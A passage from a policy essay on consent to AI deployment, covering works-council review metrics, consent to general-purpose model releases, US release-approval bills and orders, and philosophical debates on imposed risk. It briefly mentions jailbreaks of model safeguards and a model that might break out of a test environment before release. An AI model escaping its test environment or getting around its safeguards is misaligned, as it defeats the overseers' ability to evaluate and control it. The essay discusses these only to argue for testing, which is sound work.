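The scorecard can also be used to check whether the trigger works better than chance. The trigger selected 24 systems, including ten of the 15 harmful ones. Choosing 24 at random would have included nine on average. A rule that does barely better than chance is probably based on the wrong thing, for example user logs when most of the harm comes from wrong answers to customers.

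In practice, nobody would know that there were 15 harmful systems. The company would know only about the eight features the council removed and the four harms that came to light later, so it would calculate a catch rate of 8 out of 12, or 67 percent. If it never looked for harms after launch, it would count only the eight and report a catch rate of 100 percent. A high catch rate therefore means little unless somebody has searched for harms the council missed.

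One way to search is to have an outside expert examine eight of the 16 unreviewed systems, chosen at random. Five of the 16 are harmful, so an expert who recognises every harm would find two or three of them about 72 percent of the time. Doubling that number gives an estimate of four or six harmful systems among the 16. If the expert also finds the two harms the council overlooked in its own reviews, the estimated catch rate is 57 or 50 percent, either of which is close enough to the true figure to be useful.

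Estimates of delay should likewise count only the time that reviews add. Suppose each of the 24 reviews took ten weeks. For 16 of the systems, the company needed at least that long anyway to test security and train staff, so the review added no delay. The other eight systems each waited ten weeks for the council, for a total of 80 weeks rather than 240. If each week of waiting cost €5,000, the delay cost €400,000. The three harmless systems that the council refused might have been worth €100,000 each. The total cost of removing eight harmful features would then be €700,000, or €87,500 per feature.

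Whether that is too much depends on the features. It would be a lot to spend on removing a dashboard that annoyed 30 people, but little to spend on stopping software that would have rejected hundreds of valid insurance claims. The company should record how many people each feature would have affected and how badly, rather than count all eight equally. Otherwise a council could improve its score by finding many trivial faults.

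The company and the council will rarely agree on which refusals were unjustified. A neutral person could judge them using only the file the council had at the time, since a system that later proved harmless may have looked dangerous when the supplier wouldn't explain its logs. If most of the unjustified refusals involve incomplete files, the company can fix the problem by providing complete ones, without weakening the council's rights.

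The scorecard still counts improvements that a weaker rule might have achieved as effects of the consent requirement. Perhaps the employer would have removed five of the eight features as soon as the council pointed them out, as many Finnish employers might have done. In that case, the right to refuse accounts for only three of the removals. On the other hand, the 40 proposals don't include features that managers dropped beforehand because they expected a refusal. Old drafts and requests to suppliers would give some idea of how often that happens.

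A better test would compare similar systems under different rules. A company could require the council's consent for a random half of its medium-risk systems and only consultation for the rest, then have the same expert look for harms in both groups a year later. The council would have to agree to this beforehand, because it would give up its right to refuse half of the systems. One company's 40 systems would be too few. If the expert found harms in six of 20 systems in the consultation group and two of 20 in the consent group, the difference could easily be due to chance. To reliably detect a fall from 30 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 60 systems in each group. Three companies of this size could supply that many in a year if all their systems were suitable.

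## Asking for consent before a general-purpose model is released

Even a works council that spotted every harmful feature would protect only one company's staff. The same model runs inside thousands of other products, and most of the people it affects have nobody who can refuse it on their behalf. One answer is to ask for consent before the developer releases the model to anyone.

Consenting to the release of a general-purpose model means agreeing to something much vaguer than a single application. The housing company knew that its assistant would read tenants' emails, so its works council could ask what might go wrong with that use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance, because customers keep finding new ones after the release. The affected group may be everyone, including people who never use AI themselves but whose insurer or employer does.

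A mistaken release can also be permanent. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy them, and a later refusal of consent won't remove those copies. A refusal in one country also doesn't bind developers in another. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* points out that the US government has taken control of access to the strongest American models while Chinese laboratories are catching up.

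### What workplaces have that a model release lacks

Works councils function as well as they do partly because of their setting. The release of a model shares some features of that setting, but not the most basic one.

| Feature | In a German workplace | At a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded group | The employer has a list of its staff | Nobody can list the people affected |
| Elected representatives | Staff elect a works council | Citizens elect a legislature, but only for their own country |
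| Repeated dealings | Council and employer meet every month | A regulator would deal with the same few developers at every release |
| Tribunal | A conciliation committee can replace a refusal | A national court could review a regulator's decision, but only for that country |
| Off switch | The employer can turn the system off | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |

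A model can sometimes be withdrawn after its release. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the US government issued a directive restricting it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The export controls also covered the related Mythos 5. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that they effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with the government on their security. No order could have withdrawn a model whose weights were already on thousands of hard drives.

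The lack of a bounded group is the hardest gap to fill, because without one nobody can say who may vote or whether a representative speaks for the right people. Data centres come closer to a workplace in this respect, because they stand in one place and their neighbours are easy to identify. Gizmodo reports that Microsoft and Google withdrew plans for a data centre in 2025 after local opposition. But those neighbours were worried about electricity and water, and a company they turn away can train the same model somewhere else.

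### The superintelligence statement

The best-known demand for public consent to AI development is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence from October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". In its announcement, the institute complains that companies currently proceed without "broad public consent". More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates.

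The statement would require consent before development rather than before release, which makes sense if a system could do harm while its developer is still testing it. It doesn't specify who would measure buy-in, in which countries, or how much public support would count as strong. Nor does it specify whether the public would agree once to superintelligence in general or separately to each system. A law would have to settle these questions, though a short statement has to leave them out so that people from very different political camps can sign it.

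Existing polls don't show whether people would consent. According to figures quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, presents the 64 percent as agreement with the statement, but the poll question was about proof of safety, the subject of the statement's first condition. People who want proof might accept the system once scientists supplied it, or might still refuse because they expected to lose their jobs.

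### Public input to developers

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting "constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers trained a small model on each version and found that the two models were about equally capable and that the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models, but it didn't adopt the public constitution as a whole.

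In 2023, OpenAI gave ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge sample answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

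Both exercises changed a text, which many consultations fail to do. But the participants could not refuse anything. They suggested how the model should behave, and the company decided which suggestions to accept. Nobody asked them whether the company should release the model.

Citizens' assemblies on AI have also been advisory. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss what the EU should do about AI. Their recommendations went to politicians, who were free to ignore them. Such an assembly can consider whether a technology is welcome at all, which the developers' exercises avoided, but it can't delay a release without a legislature's backing.

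A developer could give such a panel real power by promising in advance not to release a model that the panel rejected. No leading developer appears to have done so. The main difficulties would be informing the panel properly and ensuring that the developer kept its promise when a competitor was about to release a similar model. Sampling would be easier, since a random sample of 1,000 people measures a population's opinion to within about 3 percentage points.

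### Approval by elected government

The United States has something like a release gate, though Congress never voted for one. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the government up to 30 days to look at the most advanced models before their release. By its express terms, the order created no licensing requirement, and the government has kept the details of the framework secret, Forlini reports. On 12 June the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It released the model generally 13 days later, after the administration had agreed.

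Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month a leading laboratory had held back its best model from general release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. The think tank, which opposes the president, objects to the absence of a statute, published rules and court review. Without them, it warns, a president could approve a model from a company his family had invested in and block a competitor's. Even supporters of strict control over releases can accept this objection, because voters can hardly consent, through the president they elected,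 to a standard they are not allowed to read.

Several bills before Congress would regulate decisions to release AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would have overridden them, leaving the federal government as the only government in the country with a say.

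| Proposal | Who decides | Can it refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, through no named body | Yes, if enacted, but only for superintelligence |
| Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | No |
| Citizens' assembly | The politicians it advises | No |
| White House framework | The president's administration | Not on paper, but the administration has delayed a release |
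| MONITOR Act | New regulator | Yes, because every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new agency | Yes, and permanently for superintelligence |

None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act would let the secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. One of its sponsors says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill from July that would let the government shut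 down or restrict risky models.

Companies are also trying to influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, goes furthest but contains no equivalent of public buy-in. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new agency has rules and a review process. AI experts would advise that agency, and the summary mentions no seats for workers or other affected groups. The act also defines superintelligence much more broadly than the statement does, including any system that matches human performance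 across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well decide that this covers models already on sale.

Approval by an elected government counts as consent only in a loose sense. Congress would set the rules and an appointed official would apply them, much as a works council signs a framework agreement and leaves someone else to judge each system. That can be legitimate, but under the three regulatory bills the official's power depends on whether a model is dangerous. The official would probably have no ground for refusing a model that passed every safety test but eliminated half the jobs in call centres, however strongly the public objected. Congress also represents only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population.

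### Consent to imposed risk

Philosophers debated consent to risk long before anyone proposed requiring it for AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick starts from the view that people have rights that others may not violate without their consent. He asks how likely a violation has to be before risking it is wrong. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car, because every journey puts strangers in some danger. If only probabilities above some threshold count, he finds it hard to see how a theory of natural rights could justify a particular threshold.

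Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, raises a similar difficulty in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) by comparing engineering with medicine. Doctors can give every patient a veto because a patient who refuses an operation stops only their own. Hansson argues that giving the same veto to everyone affected by an engineering project would be unrealistic, because hardly any project would go ahead.

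Giving a veto to everyone affected by a model that reaches billions of people would amount to banning it, even if very few of them objected. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance of refusing a particular model, and people decide independently. A group of 100 would agree unanimously about 90 percent of the time, and a group of 1,000 about 37 percent of the time. A group of 10,000 would agree unanimously about once in 22,000 attempts.

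Majority rule avoids the deadlock but lets some people expose others to a danger they refused. If 60 percent of eight billion people approved a model, 3.2 billion would bear its risks against their will. They may also have the least to gain. A software company's shareholders and a farmer who never goes online face the same danger if a model helps someone create a pandemic, but the shareholders can expect much more in return.

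Hansson's own answer is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposing someone is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. This test is stricter than weighing total benefits against total harm. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it, so large gains for some people could justify a danger to others who gain nothing. Under Hansson's test, the developer would have to show that the farmer benefits too.

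Another reply is to require compensation instead of consent. Nozick considered allowing people to impose some risks as long as they pay for the damage, and the SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability works tolerably well when an assistant leaks a company's files, but badly when the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer, and not at all if nobody survives to be compensated. Nozick also saw that people may live in fear of a harm even if they know they will be paid for it.

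Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, under which a risk is acceptable if reasonable people would agree to rules allowing it. This prevents one person who refuses everything from blocking every risk. However, it lets whoever makes the argument decide what reasonable people would agree to, and a developer is likely to decide that they would agree to its plans. Ronald Dworkin also pointed out that a contract people would have signed doesn't bind them the way a signed one does.

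Defenders of faster release add that blocking a model can also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, such as patients who need a cancer drug that the model would have helped find sooner. This is a good argument against giving one group a veto that ignores what others stand to lose. The argument is weaker when the model could cause irreversible harm, because a country that waits too long can still release the model later, although that will be too late for some patients.

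For a model that affects everyone, the most defensible arrangement is probably to let elected representatives decide, within a fixed limit on risk that no majority can raise in return for other benefits. This limit resembles the maximum error rate in the insurer example, which the staff could not bargain away. The arrangement still isn't consent by each person at risk, and its supporters would do better to say so. Its legitimacy comes from a fair procedure and shared benefits, but citizens of other countries have no part in the procedure.

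### Accepting a risk and finding it

Under the two conditions in the superintelligence statement, scientists have to establish how dangerous a system is, and the public has to decide whether to accept that danger. Ordinary citizens are well qualified to make that decision, because technical training doesn't teach anyone how much risk their children should bear in exchange for cheaper medicine. However, they can't establish how dangerous a system is. According to RUSI, the June directive arose partly from a disagreement over a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and a vote could not have settled whether the flaw was serious.

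Much of the American bills therefore deals with testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Under the other two bills, independent organisations would do the testing. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), dozens of civil society groups also asked for evaluation before both internal and external deployment. They are right to include internal use, because a model that can break out of a test environment may do so before the public has had a chance to refuse it.

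Much of the outside testing now depends on promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has the same problem as an expert whom the employer picks for its works council. Government evaluators have a different problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is meant to be independent, had to report informally to a White House office.

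The public may consent to a release without knowing about a serious danger, either because evaluators missed it or because they found it and kept it secret. Some details have to stay confidential, since a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would help attackers. A partial solution is to let a few members of a public panel read the full test results under a duty of secrecy, like that of works council members, while the other members receive a summary.

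A harder problem is that experts disagree far more about the largest risks than about ordinary ones. Engineers can estimate how often a type of bridge fails from the record of earlier bridges, but nobody has a record of superintelligent systems. A panel might hear one scientist put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and another put it at nearly zero. It could then set a rule for deciding under doubt, such as not releasing the model until the two scientists agree on a test and the model passes it.

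### One decision at release or many at the point of use

A single decision at release and separate decisions by each workplace miss different harms.

| Harm | Consent at release | Consent at the point of use |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to design a weapon | Can prevent it if testers find the ability | Misses it, because the criminal asks nobody |
| A rare fault in the model | Testers may find it with enough trials | Usually misses it |
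| A manager uses an assistant to rank staff | Usually misses it, because the ability has harmless uses | Can prevent it |
| Bad summaries of tenants' emails | Misses it, because the developer has never seen the emails | A trial can reveal it |
| Job losses across an industry | Could consider them, but the current bills focus on danger | Each company considers only its own posts |

Central testing can find rare faults that a small local trial would miss. The housing company's small trial would almost certainly have missed a fault that occurs once in 10,000 emails. A developer could run 100,000 automated trials, in which the same fault would appear about ten times. Somebody would still have to recognise it among those outputs, and the trials would have to resemble what tenants write.

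The choice between one decision and many also depends on how far the harm can spread. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are considering a model with a hidden danger. A release authority would wrongly approve such a model one time in ten, which would expose all 1,000 hospitals. The hospitals have less expertise, so each would wrongly approve it one time in five, independently of the others. If the danger stays inside each hospital that uses the model, the authority's errors expose 100 hospitals on average, and the hospitals' own errors expose 200. Separate decisions therefore expose more hospitals on average, but they leave about 800 unharmed, and the first hospitals to notice the problem can warn the others.

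If one hospital's mistake is enough to cause a disaster everywhere, the release authority allows the disaster 10 percent of the time. When the hospitals decide for themselves, the disaster is practically certain because at least one will approve. Even if each hospital wrongly approved only 1 percent of the time, all 1,000 would refuse only about once in 23,000 attempts. In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

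National release decisions have the same weakness. If ten countries each had a developer with such a model and each government had a one in ten chance of wrongly approving its release, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be 65 percent. This risk is the strongest reason for an international rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, and criticizes existing rules for dealing piecemeal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety. The superintelligence ban would direct the United States to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, but neither an American policy nor a legal argument binds foreign laboratories.

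A release authority can limit the harm from its errors by approving models in stages. GPT-5.6 went to a small group of partners before everyone else, and an authority could require such a stage and use it to collect reports from workplaces. It could also approve a model only as a hosted service, so that the developer can still withdraw it.

Decisions made where a model is used would then help correct problems missed at release. If a works council discovered that an assistant was inferring which employees were ill, it could stop the assistant's use at its own company and notify the authority. The authority could then have the developer correct the model for every customer. If the model's weights had been published, the developer could correct only its own copy.
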